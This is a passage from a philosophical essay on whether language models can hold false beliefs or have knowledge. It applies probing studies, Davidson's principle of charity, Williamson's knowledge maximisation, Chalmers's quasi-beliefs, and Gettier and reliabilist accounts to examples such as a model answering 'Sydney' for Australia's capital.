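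This is better evidence than earlier probing work gave, because one study applied all four conditions. But moderate coherence is a weakness for the Sydney answer. If a model's tags sometimes change when a sentence is reworded, one reading of "true" for a falsehood could easily be noise, and an evaluator would need to try many wordings before calling it a belief. What such probes detect is also disputed. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) denies that probing and steering reach concepts, and relates probe scores to the model's answers. If a probe detects only that the model is about to answer "Sydney", its output adds no evidence of belief beyond the answer itself.

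### What the state is supposed to do

A representation could meet all four conditions and still not be a belief, according to Hofweber and colleagues. They start from their view that truth is belief's standard of correctness, grant for the sake of argument that a model's internal states represent the world, and then argue that in a pre-trained model none of these states are beliefs:

1. A state is a belief only if truth is its standard of correctness.
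2. The standard of correctness for a model's internal states depends on what the model is supposed to do.
3. A pre-trained model is supposed to match the probabilities of the next token in its training data, and nothing more.
4. So an internal state of a pre-trained model is correct if it helps with that task and defective if it hinders it. Falsity alone does not make it defective.
5. So no internal state of a pre-trained model is a belief.

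Hofweber and colleagues grant that a model might predict text best by building a picture of the world the text describes, and that this picture would probably be largely true. But if a simpler, inaccurate picture predicted the text better, the model would be working properly with the inaccurate one, because truth would matter only as a means to prediction.

Fine-tuning can change this, they argue, because it changes what the model is supposed to do. If raters reward truthful answers, training adjusts the network partly to make its answers truthful, and truth can become part of the standard for its states. Developers could get the same result by pre-training a model on text they had selected because it was true. Text that just happened to be true wouldn't be enough, since the standard depends on the purpose of the training. On this account, the Sydney answer can express a false belief if it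 comes from a model trained to be truthful, but not if it comes from a model trained only to predict text.

Premise 3 is the most open to question. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that although evolution rewards survival and reproduction, humans came to track the truth in some areas because it helped. They use this against people who infer from a model's training objective that it cannot track truth, a claim that Hofweber and colleagues don't make. But the comparison with evolution is a problem for Hofweber and colleagues too. If the standard for a state depended only on what the whole process rewards, the standard for human states would be reproductive success, and a false belief that helped someone have more children would not be defective, which few people would accept.

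Hofweber and colleagues could answer that perception, as one part of a human, has the function of being accurate, even though evolution as a whole rewards something else. But a critic could say the same about a part of a pre-trained model. If training kept a mechanism because it improved prediction by sorting true sentences from false ones, the mechanism would seem to have the function of sorting them correctly. To defend premise 3, Hofweber and colleagues would have to explain why the functions of parts count in humans but not in models.

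### A model that repeats a common mistake

The accounts differ most clearly over misconceptions. Many people say that bats are blind, although bats can see. Suppose this mistake appears far more often than its correction in a pre-trained model's training text, and the model gives "blind" a high probability after "As everyone knows, bats are".

According to Hofweber and colleagues, the state behind this prediction is functioning correctly, so the model has no false belief about bats. A state that led the model to predict "able to see" would be accurate but defective, because it would match the text less well.

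On Schwitzgebel's account, whether a model has the false belief* that bats are blind depends on what else it would write. It might have the belief* if it also wrote, in many settings, that a bat can't tell whether a lamp is on. But a pre-trained model continues whatever text it receives. Given the opening of a zoology textbook that says nothing about bats, the same model might write a good paragraph about their eyesight, even though the opening gave it no new evidence. A model whose answer changed with the style of the prompt would fail the first and fifth conditions.

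Herrmann and Levinstein would look at the tag. If the model tags "Bats are blind" as false while predicting "blind", it has a true belief and is only reproducing what people write. If it tags the sentence as true and relies on the tag, it has a false belief. It is difficult to find a probe that can tell these cases apart, because a probe that had learned to detect what people widely believe would output "true" for "Bats are blind" in both. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) acknowledges that it is hard to separate a model's own "beliefs" from commonly held ones.

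The evaluator can address this by adding misconceptions to the probe's training data, labelled false, but only those that the model reliably corrects in every setting. She can then apply the probe to the claim about bats. Labelling other misconceptions false would assume that the model tags them as false, which is what she wants to find out. Because she uses the model's behaviour to calibrate the probe, the internal evidence is not fully independent of that behaviour.

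Suppose developers fine-tune the model for truthfulness, using raters who also think that bats are blind. The raters reward the mistake, and the model repeats it more firmly than before. Hofweber and colleagues worry about this kind of case because the feedback connects the model to what the raters believe and not directly to the truth. If the standard is whatever earned the reward, the state meets it and is still not a false belief. The state can be a false belief if the standard is instead what the developers wanted the raters to reward, because it fails that standard. This second reading fits better with what Hofweber and colleagues say about selected text, where the purpose of the training matters more than its accidental results. It also fits how we treat people, since we say that a pupil who learns from a mistaken teacher that bats are blind has a false belief, even if it earns her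 marks.

### How a state can be wrong

All of this assumes that a state inside the model can have the false content that bats are blind. A theory of content, which explains what makes a state represent one thing and not another, has to allow for such misrepresentation, because calling a state correct means nothing if no state could be incorrect. Suppose a theory holds that a state represents whatever causes it. A state that usually occurs when an animal sees a cat, but sometimes when it sees a small dog at dusk, would then represent "cat or small dog at dusk". It would be correct on both occasions, so the animal could never mistake a dog for a cat.

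*Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026) mentions two families of theory, causal and teleosemantic, that separate what a state represents from what causes it on a given occasion. In Jerry Fodor's causal theory, a state that both cats and dogs trigger represents cats if dogs would not trigger it unless cats did, while cats would trigger it even if dogs never had. In teleosemantic theories, such as Ruth Millikan's, the state represents cats because its function is to indicate them, and it can fail at that function as a heart can. Some philosophers deny that models have states with content in the teleosemantic sense, because models did not evolve. But training also keeps what works and changes what doesn't, so these philosophers need to explain why only natural selection can give a state a function.

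Herrmann and Levinstein discuss Harding's (2023) proposal to require explicitly that a representation be able to misrepresent. They don't add this requirement to their own four conditions because a model can attach a tag for truth to a false sentence, so the tag already meets it.

Even with a theory that allows error, an interpreter could deny that the model is wrong about bats by saying that its state represents something true, such as that people usually write that bats are blind. Applied everywhere, this reinterpretation would turn every false belief a model picked up from its training text into a true belief about the text. An evaluator can test it by asking questions for which the two contents predict different answers. She could ask what most people say about bats' eyesight, and then whether a bat in a sealed, silent room would react to a flash of light. If the model reports the popular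 view but correctly says that the bat would react, the interpreter's reading is plausible. If it answers both questions as though bats are blind, its state seems to be about bats.

### Whether talk of belief is misplaced

Deflationists think this effort is misplaced because it is never correct to ascribe a mental state to a language model. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* gives several examples of this view, including the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge's remark that a model is "just a statistical algorithm" and does not think. On this view, the Sydney answer is a bad prediction, and calling it a false belief adds nothing to that description.

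In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) examine two arguments against ascribing beliefs to language models. One is that beliefs aren't needed to explain a model's output, because the model only predicts the next token or only multiplies matrices. They reply that this argument works only if the technical explanation competes with the explanation by belief and is the better of the two. An account of a person's neurons does not normally compete with an account of what she believes, so deflationists need to explain why models are different. The technical explanation is also uninformative. "It predicts the next token" would fit the answer "Canberra" just as well as "Sydney", and doesn't indicate what the model will say next. Ascribing to the model the false belief that Sydney is the capital of Australia does, since it implies that the model will place the capital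 on the coast.

The reply is strongest where a wrong answer has many connected consequences like these. It is much weaker for a single output, since a model might answer "Sydney" once just because its training text contained that sentence. Grzankowski and colleagues allow that some explanations from training do compete. For instance, the many human reports a model was trained on may fully explain its own reports of conscious experience.

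The other argument, from failures of robustness, is that a model with some ability would succeed on every task for which that ability is enough. Models fail some of these tasks, so we should doubt that they have the ability. Grzankowski and colleagues answer that failures often have other causes. Models have miscounted the letters in "strawberry" because they receive words in chunks rather than letter by letter. People fail in odd ways too. Many answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although the ark was Noah's.

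These examples should also make an evaluator slower to ascribe *false* beliefs. Most people who answer "two" don't believe that Moses built the ark. They know the story but don't notice the wrong name. If a slip like this doesn't show that someone lacks knowledge, it doesn't show that they have the corresponding false belief either. A model's single answer of "Sydney" might be the same kind of slip. Robustness distinguishes a slip from a false belief, because a slip should disappear when the evaluator rewords the question, while a false belief should produce the same mistake again.

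Grzankowski and colleagues defend a "modest inflationism", which permits ascribing states such as belief and desire to models if some plausible theory defines those states in undemanding terms, but is much more cautious about consciousness. Their example is Fodor's account, on which believing p means having an internal state that represents p, can be true or false, and has the causal role that everyday psychology gives to belief. They call this state an "F-belief" and regard it as a real but lean kind of mental state, even if human belief involves more. Because the definition doesn't mention what the state is supposed to achieve, the pre-trained model's state about bats is a false F-belief if it has the right content and causal role. Hofweber and colleagues would deny that it is a belief.

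## How much error an interpreter may ascribe

An interpreter can treat almost any apparent error as a true belief by giving the belief an odd enough content, as with the model that seemed to think bats are blind. She can also ascribe almost any belief to a system if she doesn't mind ascribing errors. Philosophers have therefore proposed rules for how much error a good interpretation may contain.

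### Interpreting from scratch

In 1973 Donald Davidson described radical interpretation, in which an interpreter meets a speaker whose language she does not know at all and has to work out both what his sentences mean and what he believes. In an example Davidson adapted from his mentor W. V. Quine, a rabbit runs past and the speaker calls out "Gavagai!" The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Donald Davidson* describes how the interpreter collects many such occasions. If speakers of the language accept "Gavagai!" when and only when they can see a rabbit, she concludes that the sentence is true if and only if a rabbit is visible to the speaker.

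Davidson let the interpreter use only behaviour. In a 1974 reply, David Lewis imagined an interpreter who starts from all the facts about a man called Karl as a physical system, including his brain, and works out what he believes, desires and means. Chalmers adds a version for AI systems, in which the interpreter starts from computational facts. For a neural network, these are its structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, plus any relevant facts about its environment.

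Nobody could carry out Lewis's version, because nobody has all the facts about a brain. But researchers can have nearly all the computational facts about a model. Chalmers proposes building a "thought logging" system that turns these facts into a running list of the model's attitudes. The log of a chess program might record the goal of winning, then a judgement with credence 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, then the goal of making that move.

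An interpreter who has these extra facts still needs rules. A complete record of the activations behind the answer "Sydney" has no entry marked "belief about Australia", so the interpreter must still decide whether the state is a mistake about Australia or something else. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* argues that researchers cannot read attitudes off a model's internals without behavioural evidence. If that is right, Davidson's problem remains even for an interpreter who has the extra facts Lewis allows.

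### Davidson's argument that most beliefs are true

Whether a speaker accepts a sentence depends on what it means and on what he believes. An interpreter who knew what a model meant by "capital" could work out what it believed about Sydney, and if she knew its beliefs she could work out what it meant, but at the start she knows neither.

Davidson's solution is the principle of charity. The interpreter assumes that the speaker reasons logically and believes roughly what she would believe in his position. The name is a little misleading, since she isn't doing the speaker a favour. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Davidson thought that someone who behaved too inconsistently would have no thoughts to interpret.

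He also argued that error makes sense only against a background of true belief. One can set out the argument in five steps:

1. What a belief is about depends on the believer's other beliefs. To believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia, someone needs some idea of what a capital is and which country Australia is.
2. If most of these other beliefs were false too, nothing would make the belief one about capitals or Australia.
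3. So an interpreter can ascribe a false belief about a subject only if she also ascribes many true beliefs about it.
4. This applies to every subject, so she cannot interpret anyone as being wrong about most things.
5. It also applies to an interpreter who knows all the relevant facts. She would count a belief as true only if it was true, so most of any believer's beliefs are true.

The argument needs step 5 because an ordinary interpreter relies on her own view of what is true. Without this step, the argument would show only that she and the speaker must largely agree, and they could both be wrong. McGlynn (2012), in *Interpretation and Knowledge Maximization*, notes that Davidson used the conclusion against sceptics who think that nearly all our beliefs might be false.

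An extreme case makes step 2 plausible. Suppose a model answers "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia, but also says that Australia is a river, that capitals are a kind of food and that Sydney is a number. Insisting that the model has a false belief about Australia's capital would be strange. It might mean something else by these words, or it might have no beliefs on the subject.

The move from step 3 to step 4 is weaker. A few true beliefs might support a very large number of false ones. Someone who knows that countries have capitals, that capitals are cities and that governments usually sit in them seems to know enough to be wrong about the capital of every country, which would give him nearly two hundred false beliefs. Davidson could reply that this person needs further true beliefs to have all those countries in mind, but it is not obvious that they would outnumber the false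 ones.

It is also unclear how to count beliefs. Chalmers notes that someone who believes p is arguably disposed to believe "p or q" for every q, and would then have infinitely many beliefs. "Most beliefs are true" therefore can't be a claim about a simple count, and Davidson's argument doesn't provide an error rate above which an evaluator should stop ascribing beliefs.

Even if the argument works, it limits only the total amount of error, so any particular belief could still be false. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Davidson's interpreter should ascribe a belief she takes to be false whenever what she knows about the speaker makes this more reasonable than not. She has the most freedom to do this when the belief is far removed from what the speaker can observe. She should hesitate to say that a man staring at a rabbit in daylight believes there is no rabbit, but she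 can easily suppose he is wrong about what causes ulcers.

### Errors that make sense

In *Reference, Meaning, and Belief* (1973), Richard Grandy objected that an interpreter should not always prefer the reading on which the speaker is right. Suppose Paul arrives at a party and says, "The man with a martini is a philosopher." He is looking at a man who is drinking water from a martini glass and who is not a philosopher. The only man with a martini is out in the garden, where Paul can't see him, and he is a philosopher. It is much more natural to say that Paul has a false belief about the man in front of him than that he has a true belief about the man in the garden. An interpreter who always wanted Paul to be right would have to choose the second reading.

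Grandy proposed a principle of humanity instead. Under this principle, an interpreter should treat a speaker's beliefs and desires as connected to each other and to the world much as ours are. She should ascribe an error if we would probably make it in the speaker's situation. Davidson's own advice to imagine oneself in the speaker's position is similar, so the principle of humanity differs most from the crude version of charity, which just maximises agreement.

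If a model trained only on text from before 1980 says that stress causes ulcers, ascribing that false belief counts against an interpretation under crude charity, though the error is perhaps unavoidable. It doesn't count against the interpretation under the principle of humanity, because anyone who had read only those texts would probably believe the same. If the model said instead that bacteria cause most ulcers, an interpreter following Grandy would want an explanation for the *true* belief, and might check whether later text had got into the training data.

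Imagining oneself in a model's position doesn't explain all of its errors, though. Miscounting the letters in "strawberry" looks inexplicable in anyone who can write a good essay, unless one remembers that models receive text as tokens rather than individual letters. An interpreter of models has to replace some of this imagining with facts about how they work.

Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" makes prediction the test of an interpretation. DeVita (2026), in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, quotes the procedure from Dennett's 1987 book. The interpreter treats the system as a rational agent, works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have given its place in the world and its purpose, and predicts that it will act to further its goals in light of its beliefs.

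On this approach, the interpreter starts by ascribing true beliefs and adds false ones when her predictions fail. In Schwitzgebel's example, someone has moved the pills that a nursing robot put in a drawer. If the interpreter ascribes to the robot a true belief about where the pills are, she will predict that it will go to their new place. When it goes to the old drawer instead, she ascribes a false belief. Dennett held that a false belief needs a special history, which will consist mainly of true beliefs. Here, the robot correctly believed that it had put the pills in the old drawer, and its only mistake was believing that they were still there.

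Colin McGinn denied that interpreters need charity. The abstract of *Radical interpretation and epistemology* (McGinn 1986) describes his argument as a reductio, which tries to refute a claim by deriving something absurd from it. He argued that if charity were built into interpretation, traditional sceptical worries about the external world and other minds would not arise. They plainly do arise, so Davidson must be wrong. This would not persuade Davidson, who regarded the answer to scepticism as a benefit of his theory. He could reply that people can raise the sceptic's question even if a correct account of belief answers it.

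McGinn poses more of a challenge to Davidson by proposing that the interpreter first work out what the speaker perceives, and only then ascribe beliefs and meanings. Suppose a man in thick fog walks up to a post and greets it. The interpreter can see that the post looks like a person from where he stands. She can then ascribe to him the false belief that someone is there, without first assuming that most of his beliefs are true. But an interpreter cannot start this way with a model that has only received text, unless receiving text counts as perception.

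### The Sydney answer under two interpretations

An interpreter might think the model that answers "Sydney" has a false belief about Australia. Or she might think it uses "capital" to mean "largest city", and so expresses a true belief. The answer fits both interpretations, but further questions can distinguish between them.

| Question | Answer if it has a false belief about Australia | Answer if "capital" means "largest city" |
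|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of Turkey? | Ankara | Istanbul |
| What is the capital of Brazil? | Brasília | São Paulo |
| In which city does Australia's parliament meet? | Probably Sydney | Canberra |
| Can a parliament change which city is the capital? | Yes | No |
| What is Australia's largest city? | Sydney | Sydney |

The last question is about Sydney, but it is useless here because both interpretations predict the same answer. The question about parliament is useful but not decisive, because the model might think that Australia is like the Netherlands, where Amsterdam is the capital but parliament meets in The Hague. It could then answer "Canberra" and still believe that Sydney is the capital.

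Under the principle of charity, an interpreter should prefer the reading that leaves the model with fewer errors. Suppose she asks for the capitals of 20 countries whose capital is not their largest city, Australia among them. If the model answers "Sydney" for Australia and gets the other 19 right, it has made one error if "capital" has its usual meaning and 19 if it means "largest city". She should ascribe the false belief about Australia. If the model names the largest city all 20 times, it has made 20 errors under the usual meaning and none under the deviant one.

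Philosophers disagree about this second case. Davidson thought that shared conventions were unnecessary in principle and that interpretation concerns one speaker over time, so he could accept that this model means "largest city" by "capital" and is right 20 times. Timothy Williamson holds that individuals use words as words of a public language, whose meanings depend on the whole community. On his view, the model's sentences mean what they would mean in anyone else's English, and all 20 are false. Williamson's view has a practical advantage for a chatbot that talks to the public, because users will take "capital" in its usual sense.

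Further questions may not always settle the matter. An interpreter can often keep an unusual meaning for one word by adjusting the meanings of others. For example, she could take "Sydney" to mean Canberra and reinterpret everything the model says about harbours and opera houses. Davidson accepted that several interpretations may fit a speaker equally well, and compared choosing between them to choosing between Fahrenheit and Celsius. If a reading with a false belief and one with a deviant meaning fit all the evidence equally well, there would be no fact about which was correct. Usually they don't fit equally well, because the reinterpretations quickly become far-fetched.

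### Maximising knowledge instead of truth

Williamson agrees that an interpreter should favour some interpretations over others, but thinks the principle of charity uses the wrong criterion. In his best-known example, which McGlynn discusses at length, Emanuel wrongly believes he can tell people's characters and life histories from their faces. He looks at a stranger, Celia, and forms detailed beliefs about her. They are all false of Celia but, by coincidence, all true of Elsie, whom he has never seen or heard of.

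Suppose Emanuel makes ten such judgements, each beginning with "she", and also judges "She is standing in front of me." Only one of the eleven is true if "she" refers to Celia, but ten are true if it refers to Elsie. An interpreter who maximises the number of true beliefs would therefore choose Elsie, although Emanuel is obviously thinking about Celia, the woman he is looking at.

Williamson's rule, knowledge maximisation, is to choose the interpretation on which the subject knows the most. Emanuel can see Celia, so he knows that she is standing in front of him. He would know nothing about Elsie even if his judgements were about her, because they would be true only by luck. So on this rule his judgements are about Celia. Williamson adds that a causal connection, such as the one between Celia and Emanuel's eyes, therefore matters for what someone is thinking about because it is a channel for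 knowledge.

The same thing could happen with a chatbot. Suppose a user writes that her new colleague Ana Ruiz is a chemist in Leeds, and asks for a short biography. The model repeats these two facts and invents ten more, all of which are true of another Ana Ruiz, in Chile, who appears nowhere in its training data. An interpreter who maximises true belief would read the biography as an accurate account of the Chilean woman, while one who maximises knowledge would read it as an account of the colleague with ten errors. The second reading is clearly better, though an evaluator would still have to find out whether the model believes what it invented.

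Knowledge maximisation lets an interpreter ascribe a lot of error in cases like these, because it does not penalise false beliefs directly. Emanuel can be wrong ten times out of eleven as long as no rival interpretation gives him more knowledge. But Williamson expects much less error across a thinker's beliefs as a whole. In *Philosophical 'Intuitions' and Scepticism about Judgement* (2004), he looks for a reason to think that beliefs tend to be true, and argues that evolutionary explanations assume what they should explain. His own explanation is that reference by its nature maximises knowledge. If so, beliefs tend to be knowledge, which is stronger than Davidson's claim because not every true belief is knowledge.

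McGlynn objects that people can think about something without the knowledge Williamson's rule needs. Suppose Emanuel is looking at Celia's reflection in a mirror without realising it. The one judgement he had right, that she is standing in front of him, is now false, and he makes no other judgement of that sort. Neither interpretation gives him any knowledge, but he still seems to be thinking about Celia. McGlynn concludes that interpreters should respect causal connections without going on to explain them by knowledge. A defender of Williamson could reply that the rule applies to all of Emanuel's thoughts together, so a single case may not refute it. McGlynn mentions this reply but sets it aside, since it would equally undermine the example Williamson relies on.

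### Can an interpreter count knowledge?

*Fixing Reference by Maximizing Knowledge* (Al-Khalfa, 2025) examines how the counting would work in detail. In a case adapted from Saul Kripke, a speaker meets a butcher who introduces himself as Jones. The next day, the speaker sees a different man, Smith, raking leaves in the distance, mistakes him for Jones and accepts the sentence "Jones is raking leaves". On the usual view, "Jones" still refers to the butcher, so the speaker is wrong if the butcher is asleep at the time.

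Al-Khalfa stipulates what the speaker knows and compares two versions of the rule. One chooses the referent for "Jones" that makes the most accepted *sentences* express something the speaker knows. Of the eight sentences the speaker accepts, four express knowledge if "Jones" means the butcher, and six do if it means Smith. This version therefore selects Smith, the wrong referent. The speaker's confusion leads him to accept "Jones is this guy" and "This guy is Jones", which express the trivial knowledge that Smith is Smith if "Jones" means Smith. An interpreter using this version would count the speaker's mistake about Jones as knowledge about Smith, and so ascribe too little error.

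The other version counts each known *fact* once, however many sentences express it. This gives the right result here, by four to two, but has problems when Al-Khalfa adds to the story.

| Case | Sentences: butcher / Smith | Facts: butcher / Smith |
|---|---|---|
| Original story | 4 / 6 | 4 / 2 |
| Speaker studies Smith closely for a day | 7 / 12 | 7 / 5 |
| Speaker also remembers the butcher as "that guy" | 11 / 14 | 7 / 7 |

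In the second case, a painter asks the speaker to observe Jones, and the speaker observes Smith by mistake. Counting sentences makes "Jones" refer to Smith by an even larger margin, although a day of observation shouldn't change what a name refers to. In the third, the speaker also accepts sentences such as "That guy was at the market", where "that guy" is the butcher. These express everything he knows about the butcher without using the name. No known facts are lost whatever "Jones" refers to, so counting facts produces a tie.

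Considering the whole community does not solve the problem. Al-Khalfa imagines 100 speakers who each know ten things about Jones. Thirty of them mistake Smith for him and learn 100 things about Smith in a day. Counting sentences across the community still favours Smith. Both rules also get semantic change wrong. "Madagascar" once named part of the African mainland, and came to name the island after Marco Polo misapplied it. In Al-Khalfa's model, counting sentences picks the island from the start, while counting facts still picks the mainland when Polo is eighty and has lived on the island for years. Neither rule identifies when his statements stopped being errors about the mainland and became truths about the island.

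Williamson does restrict which knowledge a judgement expresses. He considers a variant in which Emanuel knows Elsie well and knows that all ten descriptions fit her. Williamson says Emanuel's judgements still don't express that knowledge, because he bases them on Celia's face. But this restriction doesn't help with the leaves example, since the speaker accepts "Jones is raking leaves" because he sees Smith raking them.

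Al-Khalfa shows that parallel cases produce the same scores for the rule of maximising true belief, so the problems are not a reason to return to that rule. He also allows that knowledge might have a place in a more complex theory. The problems give evaluators a reason to be careful with namesakes. A model that confuses two chemists called Ana Ruiz may have far more information about the wrong one, but that information does not turn its false statements about the right one into knowledge.

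### Counting the user's knowledge

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever adapted Williamson's rule to AI systems in 2021. According to Kim's *ChatGPT Does Not Mean Anything, Yet*, they argue that we care about what users come to know from a system, not what the system knows. They conclude that the correct interpretation of its outputs is the one that gives the *interpreter* the most knowledge. This version doesn't require the system to know or believe anything, so it can apply even if models have no minds.

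Kim argues that on this theory the outputs of current models mean nothing. His example is GPT-4, which is now several generations old. He combines the theory with Williamson's view that a belief is knowledge only if it is safe, meaning that the person could not easily have formed a false belief on a similar basis:

1. A model's outputs have meaning only if interpreting them increases the user's knowledge.
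2. GPT-4 is unreliable in some situations that users don't know about.
3. So a user who believes a correct output could easily have believed a false one on a similar basis.
4. Her belief is therefore not safe and does not count as knowledge.
5. So interpreting the outputs does not increase her knowledge, and they have no meaning.

For step 2, Kim cites two studies from 2023. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4 was likely to abandon a correct statement when someone challenged it with an absurdly bad argument. Arkoudas found that the model could describe a mathematical theory correctly and then fail badly at applying it to simple questions. Kim expects researchers to find more weaknesses, and concludes that outputs could become meaningful if companies were more open about how their models perform.

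The argument depends on what counts as a similar basis. A user who asks for the capital of France and accepts the answer relies on the model's handling of simple geography. Bad arguments can change the model's answers about other matters, but that doesn't show that she could easily have got a wrong answer to this question. If any hidden weakness in a source were enough to prevent knowledge, nobody could learn anything from a newspaper with an unreliable science section.

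Kim's conclusion would also make it impossible to say that a model's answer is wrong. "Sydney is the capital of Australia" is false only if it means something, so on his view an evaluator who marked it wrong would be marking a meaningless string. A defender of Cappelen and Dever could say that the evaluator does gain knowledge by interpreting the answer, because she learns that the model answers this question falsely. But this needs a broader version of the theory, in which knowledge about the model counts as well as knowledge about Australia.

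Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, holds that chatbots' outputs are meaningful only within a kind of make-believe, but that users can still gain knowledge from them, much as they do from scientific instruments. If he is right, an output can be a source of knowledge without having literal meaning, and Kim's first step is mistaken.

### Quasi-beliefs

These rules help an interpreter choose between interpretations, but only an interpretivist would conclude from a good interpretation that the system really has beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein apply interpretivism to language models and leave open whether the models' outputs are stable enough for them to qualify as having beliefs. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon, 2025) quotes Chalmers as saying that most philosophers reject interpretivism.

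In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers responds by keeping the interpretivist's test and dropping the claim about minds. A system has a *quasi-belief* that p if its behaviour can be interpreted as that of something that believes p. Roughly, this means the interpretation makes sense of what the system does and helps predict what it will do in a wide range of cases. Quasi-desires work the same way. When a model helps someone with a puzzle, it quasi-desires to solve the puzzle and quasi-believes that its answer is the solution. These definitions are stipulations, so they leave open whether the model also has real beliefs.

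A quasi-belief can be false. If a model books flights to Sydney for people visiting the Australian parliament and tells them they are going to the capital, it has the false quasi-belief that Sydney is the capital, even if it has no mind. But it can't have quasi-knowledge that Sydney is the capital, because an interpretation on which it knows a falsehood would be incorrect. The prefix "quasi-" sets aside questions about the model's mind, and whether Sydney is the capital doesn't depend on the model's mind.

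Chalmers admits that a system needs little to have quasi-beliefs. A Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, has them if it carries a map, since it behaves as if it believed the apartment had a certain shape. The Roomba also illustrates Davidson's point. If someone moves a chair and the Roomba keeps steering around the empty spot, we can ascribe the false quasi-belief that a chair is there, because the rest of its map is right. If the map matched the apartment nowhere, the Roomba would bump about at random, and we would have little reason to ascribe quasi-beliefs about the apartment to it.

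Congdon thinks the notion applies too easily to be useful. ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, could be said to quasi-desire to know more about the person typing, yet it seems to differ in kind from a language model. He also objects that a single prompt can reverse a model's quasi-beliefs, such as one telling it to play a villain. The ELIZA objection is not very damaging, because the test requires an interpretation to predict behaviour in a wide range of cases, and ELIZA's supposed curiosity predicts little beyond its next question. The villain objection is more serious for anyone who wants to ascribe false beliefs. If a model says that Sydney is Australia's capital only while playing the villain, the best interpretation may be that it is playing a role, and the evaluator has to choose what range of behaviour to interpret.

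DeVita objects to ordinary interpretivism as well as Chalmers's version. On the intentional stance, he says, the chess computer Deep Blue knows how to play chess and a robot vacuum wants to clean the apartment. These descriptions may predict what the machines do, but he thinks they misrepresent what is happening inside them and encourage people to imagine that the machines have human psychology. He thinks the "quasi" prefix avoids this implication but leaves explanations that are psychological in name only.

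DeVita proposes replacing the psychological words with diagrams. In a "K-state", his analogue of knowing, a query leads to a body of information derived from training, which leads to an output. A "B-state", his analogue of believing, is the same except that the output comes with an estimate of certainty between 0 and 1. But the K-state diagram doesn't require the output to be true. A model that was asked for the capital of Australia and retrieved "Sydney" from its training information would be in a K-state, just like one that retrieved "Canberra". Elsewhere DeVita describes models as knowing in the sense that they give *correct* answers, and he could add that condition to the diagram. Without it, the diagrams can show how certain a model is, but not whether it knows something or is wrong about it.

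## What knowledge requires beyond a true answer

Suppose the model now correctly answers "Canberra". The evaluator still can't conclude that it knows the answer, because a program that picked Australian cities at random would sometimes pick Canberra. What else she should look for depends on what knowledge is.

### True belief

Crispin Sartwell argued in 1992 that knowledge is just true belief. He held that a lucky guess is not knowledge because a guess is not a belief. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, quote his reason for separating the two, that "no belief stands in isolation". Nobody could believe Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes, without also having beliefs about related things, such as what a prime number is. On this view, a model that really believes Canberra is the capital of Australia knows it.

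But some people who are right by luck do seem to have beliefs. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001), William flips a coin and is confident, for no reason, that it will land tails. It does, but he didn't know that it would. *‘Knowledge is true belief’ rebutted* also objects that Sartwell's view conflicts with modesty about one's own beliefs. Suppose a model replies, "I believe it's Canberra, but I don't know." If knowledge is just true belief, a belief that isn't knowledge must be false, so this cautious reply would amount to "I believe it's Canberra, but it isn't."

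Some philosophers think "know" has both a weak sense, which requires only true belief, and a stronger one. John Hawthorne points out that if someone asks how many students know that Vienna is the capital of Austria, the right answer seems to be the number who would say "Vienna", whatever their reasons. People who report that a model "knows" 94% of the world's capitals probably use the word in the weak sense. That is harmless as long as readers don't take it to mean that the model's answers are well founded.

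### Justification and Gettier's cases

On the traditional analysis, knowledge requires justification, so William's belief is not knowledge because it is not justified. Philosophers disagree about what justifies a belief. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman hold that a belief is justified if it is the attitude that best fits the person's evidence, and that this evidence depends only on the person's own mental states. Others think that facts outside the mind can also affect whether a belief is justified.

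Someone can have a justification without being able to state it. Most people know that five plus five is ten but would struggle to defend it, so a model that can't explain its answer might still know it. But a good explanation doesn't show that the model holds its belief for the reasons it gives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Ingrid, who ignores excellent evidence that a neighbourhood is dangerous, then comes to believe it is dangerous because a black cat crosses the street. She has good reasons for her belief but doesn't hold it for those reasons. A model might likewise answer "Canberra" because of some quirk in its training, then write a correct paragraph about the Australian parliament when asked why.

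In 1963 Edmund Gettier described two cases of justified true belief that don't seem to be knowledge. In both, someone infers a true belief from a justified false one. A model could be in the same position. Suppose a usually accurate news site publishes a hoax claiming that Australia moved its capital from Sydney to Canberra last week, and the hoaxer picked Canberra at random from a map. A model with no other information reads the story and infers that the capital is Canberra. Its belief is true and it had good reason to trust the site, but it is right only by luck. The Indian philosopher Dharmottara gave a similar example in the eighth century, in which thirsty travellers mistake a mirage for water and happen to find water under a rock when they get there.

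One proposed repair is to require that the person did not infer the belief from anything false. This deals with the hoax, but an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* gives cases that the repair misses. In one, Henry drives through a county full of fake barns, which are only painted fronts, and happens to look at the one real barn. He correctly believes it is a barn and did not infer this from anything false, but he could just as easily have been looking at a fake.

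A model that looks things up can be in Henry's situation too. Suppose vandals have changed the capital in every country's entry in an online encyclopedia except Australia's. The model reads the Australian entry and answers "Canberra". It has read a true sentence in a normally reliable source, but it would have answered wrongly if the user had asked for any other country's capital.

### Reliability and safety

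Process reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if the process that formed it usually produces true beliefs. This account suits language models because an evaluator can measure how often a model is right without knowing its reasons.

A reliabilist has to decide which process to measure. Suppose a model names 97% of the world's capitals correctly, but only 60% of those that are not their country's largest city. Australia's capital belongs to both groups, so the model's answer about it came from a very reliable process or a rather unreliable one, depending on how she describes the process. This is the generality problem, which also affects reliabilist accounts of human knowledge.

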